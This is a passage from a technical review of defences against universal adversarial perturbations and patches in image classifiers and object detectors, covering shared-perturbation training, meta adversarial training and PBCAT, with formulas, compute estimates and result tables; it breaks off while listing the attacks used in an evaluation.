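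The gap was wider on ImageNet, where they trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with a limit of 10 brightness levels. Under attack, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 3.9%. The alternating version kept 42.0%, and the version using half the compute kept 28.3%, about a third less. Both versions also lost seven or eight percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

The CIFAR-10 result held up reasonably well when Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented the method in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*. After 2,000 attack steps, accuracy was 89.8% for a wide network and 88.5% for a smaller one. Metzen and colleagues got a much worse result on Tiny ImageNet, where they allowed perturbations of up to 20 brightness levels and searched over many attack settings. A model trained with the alternating method scored 46% on clean images and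 17% under the strongest universal perturbation.

### From faint noise to a patch

All of these results are for faint perturbations of the whole image. The method carries over to patches, but the update has to change. With $r_i$ as the random placement for image $i$ and $n$ images in the batch, it becomes

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta L\big(\theta,A(x_i,\delta,r_i),y_i\big)\Big)\Big).$$

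The patch appears in a different place in each image, so the training code has to align the gradients with the patch's pixels before averaging them. The random placement also makes the average noisier than it would be for a fixed pattern covering the whole image.

The step size also needs a new value. For faint noise, $\varepsilon$ is both the limit on the perturbation and the step size. A patch pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, so a step equal to the limit would be 1 and would turn black pixels white in one update. Metzen and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.01$, so a pixel needs 100 updates to cross the full range. They did not tune this value extensively.

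By the cost formula, the 11-hour Tiny ImageNet training would take about 22 hours with alternating updates or about 11 hours with the low-cost version, compared with roughly 570 days with a strong attack before every update.

### Sharing a perturbation within part of a batch

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, took a middle course between one perturbation per image and one for the whole dataset. Their method, shared adversarial training, starts again for every batch:

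1. Split the batch of $d$ images into groups of $s$ images.
2. Start one random perturbation for each group.
3. Run the whole batch forward and backward, average the pixel gradients within each group, and take a PGD step on each group's perturbation.
4. Repeat step 3 until the perturbations have had $K$ steps, then update the model on the perturbed images.

With $s=1$, this is ordinary image-specific training. Larger groups bring the attack closer to a universal one. If $\rho^{(s)}$ is the average loss under the best perturbations for groups of $s$ images, and $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ is the loss under the best universal perturbation, then

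$$\rho^{(1)}\ge\rho^{(2)}\ge\rho^{(4)}\ge\dots\ge\rho^{(d)}\ge\rho_{\text{uni}}.$$

Splitting a group of images in two and giving each half its own patch never weakens the attack, for the same reason that image-specific patches do at least as much damage as universal ones. Training on large groups therefore prepares the model for something closer to the real threat and wastes less effort on attacks that only work when the attacker knows the image.

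Sharing a pattern among more images takes almost no extra compute, because each attack step processes the whole batch once, however the trainer divides it into groups. On CIFAR-10, an epoch with four attack steps took 189 seconds with or without sharing. Two older defenses that repeatedly computed universal perturbations with a slower algorithm took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds. A larger group may need more attack steps, though, because a pattern that fools 64 images is harder to find than one that fools a single image, and a few steps from a random start may leave it weak. A group larger than the batch would also require processing more images at every step.

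Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the size of the smallest universal perturbation that made a model misclassify at least 75% of test images. Their undefended CIFAR-10 model had a robustness of 14.9 brightness levels. Among models with about 90% clean accuracy, robustness was about 38 when each training image had its own perturbation, 37 when groups of eight images shared one, and 44 when groups of 64 did. Preliminary experiments showed diminishing returns for groups larger than 64. Like Shafahi and colleagues, they capped the loss to keep a few images from dominating a group. Their cap was much lower, at $-\log 0.2\approx1.6$, so the attacker gained nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 20%.

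Sharing made models less robust to image-specific attacks. Mummadi and colleagues also trained networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and attacked them to produce a false scene of the attacker's choice. A universal attack needed up to 62.5 brightness levels against the model trained with separate perturbations and 111.7 against the one trained with shared perturbations. An image-specific attack needed 11 levels against the model trained with separate perturbations but only 5.9 against the one trained with shared perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that an image-specific perturbation can erase features of the scene it was made for, while a universal one can only add misleading features, and that shared training mostly teaches models to resist added features.

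For patches, Metzen and colleagues put the whole batch of 128 images into one group and used five steps of size 0.2, enough to change any pixel from black to white.

### Later methods

*Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024) uses a shared perturbation only as a starting point. The method adds the perturbation to each image, computes the pixel gradients there, and uses them for a single FGSM step specific to that image. The same gradients also update the shared perturbation. The method aims to make the model resist image-specific noise without catastrophic overfitting, a collapse in robustness that can occur in one-step training.

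*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared this method with more than twenty others on CIFAR-10, using the same network and training schedule. It took 2,552 seconds to train and reached 49.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Multi-step PGD training took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.5%, while plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and reached only 37.3%. The shared starting point therefore gave most of the benefit of multi-step training in just over a third of the time, though the test covered only image-wide noise.

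In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) fine-tune a network without generating universal perturbations. They observed that such perturbations concentrate the activity in a network's deep layers on a few neurons. Their method takes several gradient steps on each training image to produce a similar concentration, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data and took 7 to 36 minutes per network.

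After fine-tuning, the success rate of universal perturbations aimed at one class fell from 79.4% to 2.8% of images, and the rate for patches covering 2% of the image fell from 60.1% to 1.4%. However, Sun and colleagues appear to have optimized these attacks against the original networks. If so, the low rates are weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive attack.

### The case for and against a single patch

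The argument for keeping one patch is that the model's weights change so little per update that a strong patch probably stays strong, and a single attack step can improve it further. Pan and Yao's timings support this, since a shared pattern made single-step attacks much more useful for training.

Mummadi and colleagues doubted from the start that a perturbation updated in such small increments could keep up with the weights. Metzen and colleagues added that a model can easily overfit to a single patch even while the patch is changing. At 0.01 per step, the patch looks almost the same for dozens of batches, so the model can learn to ignore that pattern and remain vulnerable to very different ones. The patch may also get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, because small gradient steps cannot move it to a stronger pattern elsewhere.

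Benz and colleagues found direct evidence that one perturbation is too narrow. A universal perturbation lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on most classes but not on birds, so training on it would do little to protect that class. They kept a separate perturbation for each class. Each image still received only one, so the number of passes did not increase. Accuracy under universal attack rose from 89.8% to 94.8% on the wide network, and from 81.3% to 90.4% on ten classes of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it rose by only about two points.

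Two experiments on infrared images show what can happen when the patch stays fixed during training. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) fine-tuned a model that interprets infrared images in words, using randomly transformed copies of one universal patch. That patch then succeeded on 15.33% of attempts, but a patch re-optimized against the fine-tuned model succeeded on 78.00%. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), retraining an object detector on another attack's patches worked much better. The attack success rate fell from 86.21% to 28.16% and rose only to 36.89% after re-optimization. This may be because the first experiment adjusted only a small set of added weights, while the second retrained the detector.

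On Tiny ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues' strongest patch attacks cut accuracy below 10% both for training with a single shared patch and for shared adversarial training. A patch that changes slowly should be harder to overfit to than a fixed one, but that was not enough to protect the models from these attacks.

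## A stored set of patches that evolves with the model

A single shared patch takes little compute to maintain, but the model can learn to ignore it and stay vulnerable to other patches. *Meta Adversarial Training* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) keeps a large set of patches instead. For each batch, it takes patches from the set, improves them for a few attack steps, trains the model on the improved versions and updates the set. Earlier attack steps have already strengthened the stored patches, so a few more should be enough to fit them to the current model.

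Earlier researchers trained on sets of universal perturbations that they computed in advance or added to slowly. In meta adversarial training, the patches keep changing until training ends.

### One training step

For each image $x$ in a batch, the method does the following:

1. Draw a few stored patches at random, each with a random placement, and keep the one that gives the highest loss on this image.
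2. Start from that stored patch, $\Xi$, and take $K$ attack steps on the image.
3. Train the model on the image with the improved patch.
4. Move the stored patch part of the way toward the improved one.

The attack in step 2 is the patch version of PGD, except that it starts from $\Xi$ instead of noise and aims at a particular wrong class. Each stored patch has its own target class $y_{\text{target}}$ and its own step size $\alpha$. With $\delta^0=\Xi$, each attack step is

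$$\delta^{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta^{k}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\theta,A(x,\delta^{k},r),y_{\text{target}})\big)\Big).$$

The minus sign is there because the attack lowers the loss for the target class, which makes the model more likely to predict that class. After $K$ steps, the stored patch moves by the rule

$$\Xi\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\delta^{K},$$

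where $\sigma$ sets how far it goes. Metzen and colleagues used $\sigma=0.25$. Suppose that a stored pixel has a brightness of 0.40 and five attack steps of 0.02 all make it brighter. The model then trains on a patch in which that pixel is 0.50, but the stored value only rises to 0.425.

The stored patch moves only a quarter of the way toward the improved patch because the improved patch is fitted to one image. All $K$ steps use the same image and placement, which makes the gradients less noisy, but the result partly exploits details of that image. Each partial move keeps some of the improvement, and over many images the changes fitted to individual images should average out while the changes that help on all of them add up.

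The rule comes from REPTILE, a meta-learning algorithm that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman published in 2018. It looks for initial values from which a few optimization steps are enough to do well on a new task. These values are usually the weights of a neural network, but here they are the pixels of a patch, and each new task is to attack a slightly different model on a different image.

The model therefore trains on image-specific patches that start out close to universal, never on a truly universal patch. Metzen and colleagues accept that this introduces bias, but expect it to be small as long as $K$ is ten or less.

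### The shared patch as a special case

The method turns into training with one shared patch if the set holds a single patch, $K=1$ and $\sigma=1$. With $\sigma=1$, the old patch drops out of the rule and the improved one replaces it:

$$\Xi\leftarrow(1-1)\,\Xi+1\cdot\delta^{1}=\delta^{1}.$$

With $K=1$, the improved patch is one attack step away from the old one. If the attack simply raises the loss for the correct class $y$ instead of aiming at a target, the whole update is

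$$\Xi\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Xi+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\Xi L(\theta,A(x,\Xi,r),y)\big)\Big),$$

which is the shared-patch update for a batch of one image.

The two methods update the patch slightly differently for larger batches. Training with a shared patch averages the gradients over the batch and then takes the sign, so every pixel moves by a full step. When several images use the same stored patch, meta adversarial training improves a separate copy for each image and then averages the copies. If the gradient points toward a brighter pixel on 60% of the images and a darker one on 40%, the shared patch moves by $\alpha$, but the average of the copies moves by only $0.2\alpha$.

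Metzen and colleagues argue that a single step is a poor way to learn a starting point. One gradient shows how to change the current patch, but not how the gradient itself will change over later steps, so it can't show whether the patch is a good place to start a longer attack. With several steps, the later gradients provide some of that information.

### Keeping a thousand patches different

A single patch can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, and Metzen and colleagues expect at least one such maximum for each class. They therefore made the set's size roughly proportional to the number of classes, and used 1,000 patches for Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes.

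Assigning the target classes in rotation gives each class exactly five patches. This keeps the patches from all drifting toward the same weakness, which would remove the benefit of a large set. Each patch also has a fixed step size, drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.1 so that every factor of ten is equally likely. Large steps produce very different patterns, while small steps make fine adjustments to the existing one.

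The training settings limit how much a stored patch can change. In 75 epochs, the model sees 7.5 million training images, or 7,500 for each stored patch. With 128 images per batch, an average patch comes up about once every eight model updates and changes roughly 7,000 times during training. Five attack steps with $\sigma=0.25$ move a pixel by at most $1.25\alpha$ per change. A pixel could therefore go from black to white in eight changes at the largest step size, but would need 8,000 changes in the same direction at the smallest. A patch updated with the smallest step size thus stays fairly close to its initial values.

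The starting patterns therefore matter. Metzen and colleagues initialize each stored patch with a training image of its target class, shrunk from 64×64 to 24×24 pixels. A small picture of a goldfish already provides some evidence for "goldfish", which the attack steps then strengthen. If the patches started as random noise, the attack steps would have to create such features from scratch.

In the first step of the procedure, the method draws five combinations of stored patch and placement for each image, measures the loss for each, and starts the attack from the one with the highest loss. It therefore selects stale patches, which the model already handles well, less often. This selection is also a crude location search, because each candidate has its own placement.

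Storage is negligible. A thousand color patches of 24×24 pixels contain about 1.7 million numbers, or 7 megabytes at ordinary precision.

### The compute per model update

The $K$ attack steps and the model update take $K+1$ forward and $K+1$ backward passes, as in ordinary patch training. Choosing the worst of $n$ candidates adds $n$ forward passes. With $F$ and $B$ again as the times for a forward and a backward pass, the total is

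$$(K+1)(F+B)+nF.$$

For $K=5$ and $n=5$, this comes to 11 forward and 6 backward passes, compared with 6 of each for ordinary patch training with five steps. If $n=1$, the method picks a stored patch at random and skips the extra passes. Moving the stored patches takes almost no time because it is simple arithmetic on a few thousand pixels.

Metzen and colleagues report that their two-day training run took only one hour longer than ordinary adversarial training, but more than four times as long as standard training, which took 11 hours. The method lets developers avoid the long attack they would otherwise need to produce equally strong patches.

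The one-hour difference is hard to reconcile with five extra forward passes per update. Even if a forward pass takes only a third of the 0.68 seconds for a standard update, five of them would add more than a second per update, or about 18 hours over the whole run. Metzen and colleagues do not specify how many candidates the timed version used, but a one-hour difference fits the version with $n=1$ much better.

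### Attacks on the finished models

Metzen and colleagues attacked every model with new universal patches and did not reuse any of the stored ones. They varied their 2,500-step attack in several ways to make it less likely to stop at a weak local maximum:

- They tried seven step sizes and three values of momentum, which carries part of the previous steps over into the next one.
- Some attacks started from random noise and others from a training image, shrunk or cropped to the size of the patch.
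- A low-frequency version passed the patch through a filter that removes fine detail. This limits what the attacker can draw, but it can make the optimization better behaved and lead to stronger patches.
- A transfer attack ran after every epoch of training and started from the most damaging patch found in earlier epochs. It can catch a model that is still vulnerable to an old patch even though attacks from noise or images no longer find it.

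Without the transfer attack, the grid has 84 combinations. At about 14 minutes each, attacking one model with all of them would take around 20 hours on a V100, almost twice as long as standard training. They trained every classifier five times and averaged the results, so chance differences between training runs matter less here than in Rao and colleagues' experiments.

### Tiny ImageNet results

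All the classifiers had the same architecture and faced 24×24 patches at random positions. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging settings for each type of attack, and the last column gives the worst result across all types.

| Training | Clean | Random start | Image start | Low-frequency | Transfer | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Image-specific, five steps | 57% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 6% |
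| Shared within each batch, five steps | 58% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 33% | 6% |
| One shared patch | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 53% |

The model trained with one shared patch looked fairly robust when the attack started from noise, keeping 41% accuracy even after the search over step sizes and momentum. When the attack started from an image, accuracy fell to 9%. The model had learned to resist patches like the one it trained on, which also started from noise, so a tester who relied on random restarts would have missed the problem.

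Attacks from random noise did break the other two baselines, but Metzen and colleagues found that only a few combinations of step size and momentum worked well. A tester who used one default setting might have thought both models were robust. The researchers suspect that earlier studies overestimated robustness for this reason.

Meta adversarial training kept 53% accuracy under the worst attack, two points below the standard model's accuracy on clean images. Its own accuracy on clean images was four points higher than the standard model's. Metzen and colleagues attribute the higher clean accuracy to regularization, meaning that the patches stop the network from memorizing its training images. Pasting random noise or pieces of other images into the training images takes no attack steps, but it left accuracy under the worst attack at 2%, so patches alone do not explain the robustness.

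The gap between 53% and the baselines' 6–9% probably overstates the full method's advantage. Metzen and colleagues ran the baselines as modified versions of their own method and did not tune the step sizes extensively. All three baselines started from random noise, while the full method started from images.

The image-specific baseline was especially weak. It drew a random step size for each image from the same wide range as the stored patches. Two thirds of those step sizes were below 0.01, so five steps could change a pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. Most of its training patches therefore stayed close to random noise. Small steps work for a stored patch, whose changes accumulate over thousands of uses, but they make little sense for a patch discarded after one update. Five larger steps might have produced a more robust model, although the baseline that shared one patch within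 each batch used steps of 0.2 and did no better.

### Which parts matter

Metzen and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. The table adds the number of passes per model update, calculated from the cost formula.

| Version | Forward + backward passes | Clean | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11 + 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Stored patches start from noise | 11 + 6 | 58% | 23% |
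| No target classes | 11 + 6 | 58% | 50% |
| Full replacement ($\sigma=1$) | 11 + 6 | 58% | 50% |
| Stored patch chosen at random ($n=1$) | 6 + 6 | 58% | 48% |
| One attack step ($K=1$) | 7 + 2 | 58% | 45% |

The starting patterns matter most by far, and they add no compute. Replacing the starting images with noise cut the worst-case accuracy from 53% to 23%. The noise version still scored 56% against attacks that started from noise but only 32% against attacks that started from images, which is a milder form of the weakness in the shared-patch model. It is also the fairest version to compare with the baselines because its starting patterns give it no advantage, and it still beat them by at least 14 points.

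By contrast, the meta-learning rule contributed little on its own. Full replacement led to a three-point drop, as did removing the target classes. Without targets, the model did slightly better against attacks started from images and against low-frequency patches, and did worse only against the transfer attack. Metzen and colleagues also varied the size of the set and found that larger sets gave more robust models. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping many patches and starting them from images, and less from how they are updated.

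The last two rows are the most useful for saving compute. Choosing stored patches at random reduces the passes from 17 to 12 and lowers the score by five points. Taking one attack step instead of five reduces the passes from 17 to nine and lowers the score by eight points. This one-step version needs fewer passes than the five-step image-specific baseline, which scored 6%. A strong starting patch can evidently replace most of the attack steps.

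Combining the two cuts would reduce the count to two forward and two backward passes, twice the compute of standard training. By that count, the Tiny ImageNet run would take about 22 hours. Metzen and colleagues did not report this combination for classifiers. They found no benefit in choosing the worst of ten candidates instead of the worst of five.

### A traffic-light detector

The second test used YOLOv3, a fast object detector, on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset. The patches measured 64×64 pixels in images of 1280×704, or 0.45% of the area, and never covered a traffic light. An attacker could therefore only affect the detection of real lights from elsewhere in the image, or make the detector detect lights that were not there.

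The settings were more modest than for the classifier. The dataset has four classes, so the set held ten patches. The default version took three attack steps, chose stored patches at random and started them from noise. The test attacks ran for 4,000 steps with four images per step. They used several step sizes and low-frequency filters, and three versions of the loss, including one that left out false detections to focus on hiding real lights.

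Metzen and colleagues measured recall, the share of real lights that the detector finds, and mean average precision (mAP), which also falls when the detector reports lights that do not exist. All the detectors had an mAP of 41% on clean images. The table shows the results under the worst attack and the compute relative to standard training, calculated from the cost formula.

| Training | Stored patches | Attack steps | Compute | Recall | mAP |
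|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0 | 1× | 37% | 9% |
| One shared patch | 1 | 1 | 2× | 45% | 26% |
| Meta adversarial, noise starts | 10 | 3 | 4× | 43% | 35% |
| Meta adversarial, image starts | 10 | 3 | 4× | 42% | 38% |
| Meta adversarial, noise starts | 10 | 1 | 2× | 43% | 27% |
| Meta adversarial, noise starts | 1 | 1 | 2× | 43% | 17% |

Training with one shared patch is enough if the aim is only to stop a patch from hiding real lights. The standard detector and the one trained with a shared patch both had 47% recall on clean images. Under attack, recall fell to 37% for the standard detector and 45% for the one trained with a shared patch. No version of meta adversarial training did better.

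False detections were the harder problem. With a shared patch, mAP stayed at 40% under attacks that started from noise, but fell to 29% when they started from images and 26% with the low-frequency filter. The same pattern appeared on Tiny ImageNet. Meta adversarial training with image starts kept mAP at 38%, three points below its clean score. The patches that still caused false detections often looked like traffic lights, though Metzen and colleagues think they would not fool a human.

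The last two rows don't clearly support Metzen and colleagues' conclusion that performance declines as their method gets closer to the shared-patch method. With one attack step, ten stored patches gave an mAP of 27%, about the same as the 26% from the shared-patch method at the same compute. One stored patch gave only 17%, well below the shared-patch method, which it closely resembles. This may be because the shared patch had a fixed step size of 0.01, while the single stored patch used the random range, which includes steps a hundred times smaller.

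Storing ten patches thus had no clear benefit on the detector until the attack also used more steps. On Tiny ImageNet, a thousand patches worked well with a single step, but those patches started from images, and the method could choose among five candidates. The detector experiments did not combine image starts with a single attack step, which would have been the most interesting low-compute version.

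### Untested attacks and missing retests

All the gradient attacks in these experiments optimized universal patches. Image-specific patches are at least as damaging, so the 53% figure is optimistic when the attacker knows the image. The model may have some protection against image-specific patches, because its training patches received their last five steps on a single image. However, Mummadi and colleagues found that training on shared perturbations left networks more exposed to image-specific ones. A supplementary test used Patch-RS, a random-search attack that needs no gradients, but the paper does not specify whether its patches were universal or image-specific.

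The attacks also averaged over random placements instead of searching for the most damaging position in each image. Patch size is less of a concern, because Metzen and colleagues tested other sizes on Tiny ImageNet and their method still outperformed other methods for patches smaller than 40×40 pixels (39% of the image).

The model trained with the full method may also be especially good at resisting patches that began as training images, because it trained on such patches. The image-start attacks began the same way, so they may overstate its robustness. The version trained from noise had this kind of gap, scoring 56% against noise starts but 23% in the worst case. Low-frequency and transfer attacks did not reveal a comparable gap in the full method, but an attacker could also start from textures, pictures from another dataset or patches made for a different model.

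No independent retest appears to have been published, though one would settle some of these questions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes the method without testing it. Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison of detector defenses, saying that it was designed for classifiers and would be difficult to adapt, partly because they expected its compute to grow with the number of objects, although Metzen and colleagues had already trained the traffic-light detector with it four years earlier.

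The Tiny ImageNet experiments would be the easiest to repeat because Bosch Research's public code, *meta-adversarial-training* (2020), includes an implementation for patches on that dataset, last changed in January 2021. ImageNet would be a more demanding test. At five patches per class, the set would grow to 5,000. With the same batch size, each patch would be used only about once every 39 model updates instead of every eight, so it would have more time to go out of date.

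## Recycling gradients to train object detectors

Even in its lowest-compute form, meta adversarial training needs one attack step for every model update, which doubles the compute of ordinary training. Free adversarial training avoids this separate step by taking the gradients for the weights and for the attack from the same backward pass, as the low-compute version of the shared perturbation does. Shafahi and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for image-specific noise. In 2025, Li and colleagues used the same idea in PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training) to train object detectors on patches.

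### Replaying each batch

A shared perturbation gets one attack step per batch and grows stronger over thousands of batches. An image-specific perturbation doesn't have that time, because the trainer moves on to other images after one update. Free adversarial training therefore keeps each batch for $m$ updates in a row, known as replays, and cuts the number of epochs $N$ to match:

```
initialize weights θ; set perturbation δ to 0
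repeat N/m times:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        repeat m times:
            g_θ, g_x ← both gradients of the loss on x + δ,
                       from one backward pass
            update θ to lower the loss
            δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)
```

Each batch now takes $m$ forward and backward passes per epoch, but there are only $N/m$ epochs, so the total is the same as in ordinary training:

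$$\frac{N}{m}\times m\,(F+B)=N(F+B).$$

Free training differs from PGD training in two ways. PGD training takes all its steps for a batch with the weights fixed, then trains the model only on the final perturbation. Free training updates the weights after every step, so the model also learns from the intermediate perturbations. PGD training also starts a new perturbation for each batch, while free training starts from the previous batch's perturbation, even though it was made for different images.

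Replays could harm the model even without an attack. The model sees the same few images many times in a row and then not again for a long time, so it might forget what it learned from them. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training ordinary classifiers with replays. Accuracy fell as $m$ grew, but even with 16 replays it stayed above the clean accuracy of a classifier trained with seven-step PGD.

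On CIFAR-10, free training matched PGD training in about a seventh of the time. The last column shows accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Free, 2 replays | 816 | 91.5% | 33.9% |
| Free, 4 replays | 800 | 87.8% | 41.2% |
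| Free, 8 replays | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| Free, 10 replays | 785 | 83.9% | 46.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Ten restarts of the attack left the comparison almost unchanged, at 46.3% for eight replays and 45.5% for PGD.

Free training did less well on ImageNet. With perturbations limited to 4 brightness levels, a ResNet-50 trained with four replays kept 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack. One trained with two-step PGD kept 36.3% and was four points more accurate on clean images, but took 3.5 times as long to train. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the gap in accuracy under attack by using free training on a larger network, ResNet-152, which kept 36.0%. This took about 2.4 times as long as free training on the ResNet-50, but less time than two-step PGD on the ResNet-50.

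More replays did not always help. With a limit of 2 brightness levels, accuracy under attack on ImageNet peaked at 43.4% with four replays and fell to 40.0% with eight. Free training is still a standard point of comparison, and the experiments in *SORA* (2026) include it with eight replays.

### Detectors and their backbones

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, applied free training to object detection, again with image-wide noise. They mostly used Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region. Their main measure was AP50, the average precision when a detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

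Against noise on this detector, recycling gradients with four replays worked almost as well as training with ten-step PGD and took about a tenth of the time. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 kinds of objects, it gave an AP50 of 32.2 under an attack on the detector's classifications, compared with 32.4 for PGD. Two replays gave only 25.7, and six gave 31.1.

These results relied on a robust backbone. The backbone is the part of a detector that extracts features from the image, and developers usually take it from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Li, Chen and Hu took theirs from an adversarially trained classifier. With the optimizer and learning rate unchanged, this raised AP50 under attack from 19.0 to 29.0. Lowering the backbone's learning rate and changing the optimizer raised it further to 32.2. Ten times as much adversarial training on the detection data could not make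 up for an ordinary backbone.

### How PBCAT makes its patches

PBCAT follows the same recipe but adds a patch to about half of the objects in each image. Li and colleagues left the other objects without patches so that the detector would stay accurate on them. The main settings for Faster R-CNN were as follows:

```
start from an adversarially pre-trained backbone
δ_patch ← 0;  δ_noise ← 0;  δ ← 0
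for each batch of images x with labeled boxes y:
    repeat 8 times:
        g_θ, g_x ← both gradients of the detection loss on x + δ,
                   from one backward pass
        update θ to lower the loss
        δ_noise ← clip(δ_noise + 4/255 · sign(g_x), −4/255, 4/255)
        δ_patch ← clip(δ_patch + 8/255 · sign(g_x), −64/255, 64/255)
        M ← mask that keeps the 32 of 64 sub-patches
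            with the largest gradients in each patch
        δ ← M · δ_patch + δ_noise
```

Each patch starts as a square, and its center is drawn at random from a bell curve around the middle of the object's box. If the patch were always in the same position in the box, it would reveal the box's edges, and the detector might learn to rely on the patch instead of the object. The side of the square is $\sqrt{2}/5\approx0.28$ times the diagonal of the box, so the patch covers 16% of a square box.

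PBCAT then divides each patch into a grid of 8×8 sub-patches and averages the size of the pixel gradients in each one. It keeps the half with the largest averages and removes the patch from the rest, so the changed pixels cover about 8% of a square box. Unlike Wu and colleagues' shortlist of positions, this selection needs no extra forward passes, because it uses gradients from a pass that PBCAT needs anyway.

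The noise over the whole image is meant to prepare the detector for attacks that cover a larger area, such as clothing with an adversarial texture. Li and colleagues found that using larger patches instead slowed training and made the detector less robust. They suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object. The noise changes the image by at most 4 brightness levels, so the object stays recognizable.

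These training patches are weaker than real ones because PBCAT shifts existing pixels by at most 64 of 255 levels, while an attacker can set the pixels of a real patch freely. Each step is 8 levels, so a pixel that starts unchanged reaches that limit only if all eight replays move it in the same direction.

The published pseudo-code also averages the pixel gradients over the batch, which would give every image the same perturbation. This is probably a notation error, because the objects, and therefore the patches, are in different places in each image.

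### How many passes the other methods need

Li and colleagues justify PBCAT partly by counting the passes that earlier methods would need on a detector. In their formulas, $n$ is the number of objects in an image, $k$ the number of attack steps, $t$ the number of positions tried and $p$ the number of stored patches that meta adversarial training compares. The table applies the formulas to ten objects, using settings from the original classifier experiments. The last column gives a recount that includes the pass that updates the weights and assumes each pass handles all the patches in an image together.

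| Method | Their formula | Passes for ten objects | Recount: forward + backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues (25 steps, 4 directions) | $nk(1+t)$ | 1,250 | 126 + 26 |
| Wu and colleagues (30 steps, 10 shortlisted positions) | $n(t+k)$ | 400 | 42 + 32 |
| Meta adversarial training (5 steps, 5 candidates) | $n(p+1)$ | 60 | 11 + 6 |
| PBCAT | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 |

Li and colleagues' formula for meta adversarial training doesn't match the method. It includes only one attack step, however many the trainer takes, while Metzen and colleagues count $K+1$ forward and backward passes plus one forward pass for each candidate. The formula gives six passes for one object, which is too few, and 60 for ten objects, which is too many.

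The factor $n$ applies only if the trainer optimizes the patches one at a time. They can all share one backward pass, as they do in PBCAT. In a location search, the trainer can also move all the patches at once, run one forward pass and compare each object's loss separately, since the detection loss is a sum over the labeled boxes. The comparison is approximate, because a patch on one person can affect whether the detector finds the person next to them, but sharing passes removes most of the growth in compute with $n$.

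PBCAT still needs the fewest passes. If a forward and a backward pass count equally, the other three methods need between 8 and 76 times as many as PBCAT, not the 60 to 1,250 times given by the original formulas. Most of that reduction comes from free training, which Rao's and Wu's training could also have used for the pixel updates.

### Training time and the cost of the backbone

Li and colleagues used eight RTX 3090 graphics processors to train each detector on COCO, a dataset of about 118,000 photographs covering 80 kinds of objects. They compared the training times with those of Li, Chen and Hu's method, which uses only image-wide noise.

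| Detector | Image-wide noise | PBCAT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 hours | 44 hours | 29% |
| FCOS | 26 hours | 38 hours | 46% |
| DN-DETR | 32 hours | 48 hours | 50% |

FCOS finds objects in a single stage, without first proposing regions, and DN-DETR is based on a transformer. Li and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to choosing the patch locations, which their code does on the CPU. Moving that work to GPUs should reduce the extra time.

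PBCAT describes its cost as comparable to standard training but gives no time for a standard run. The claim should hold for each model update, since the number of passes is the same. Whether it holds for the whole run is less clear, because PBCAT used 48 epochs, while the basic schedule for Faster R-CNN has 12. If the 48 epochs include the replays, as the pseudo-code implies, the detector went through the dataset only six times and saw each image for eight updates in a row.

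The training times also leave out the backbone, a ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues downloaded after other researchers had trained it adversarially on ImageNet. Li, Chen and Hu estimate that such training takes three or four times as long as ordinary ImageNet training. Shafahi and colleagues took 174 hours on four P100 processors to train a ResNet-50 with two-step PGD. That is about 700 processor-hours, compared with about 350 for PBCAT on Faster R-CNN. The P100 is a much older and slower processor, so this doesn't show that the backbone takes twice as much compute, but the amount is clearly not negligible.

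Developers who can use a public adversarially trained backbone don't have to repeat this computation, but others do. Li and colleagues left out the popular YOLO detectors because these have custom backbones for which no adversarially trained versions were available. Free training could reduce the compute needed to train a new backbone, although the ImageNet results suggest that the backbone would also be somewhat less robust.

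### Results under adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues attacked the finished detectors with four kinds of patterns:

- PGDPatch puts an image-specific patch on every object and optimizes it for 200 steps. The scores are averages over all 80 COCO classes.
- AdvPatch is a universal patch that hides people from a detector. The test images came from Inria, a dataset of photographs of pedestrians.
- AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that covers a person's clothes.
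- AdvCaT also covers the clothes but looks like ordinary camouflage.

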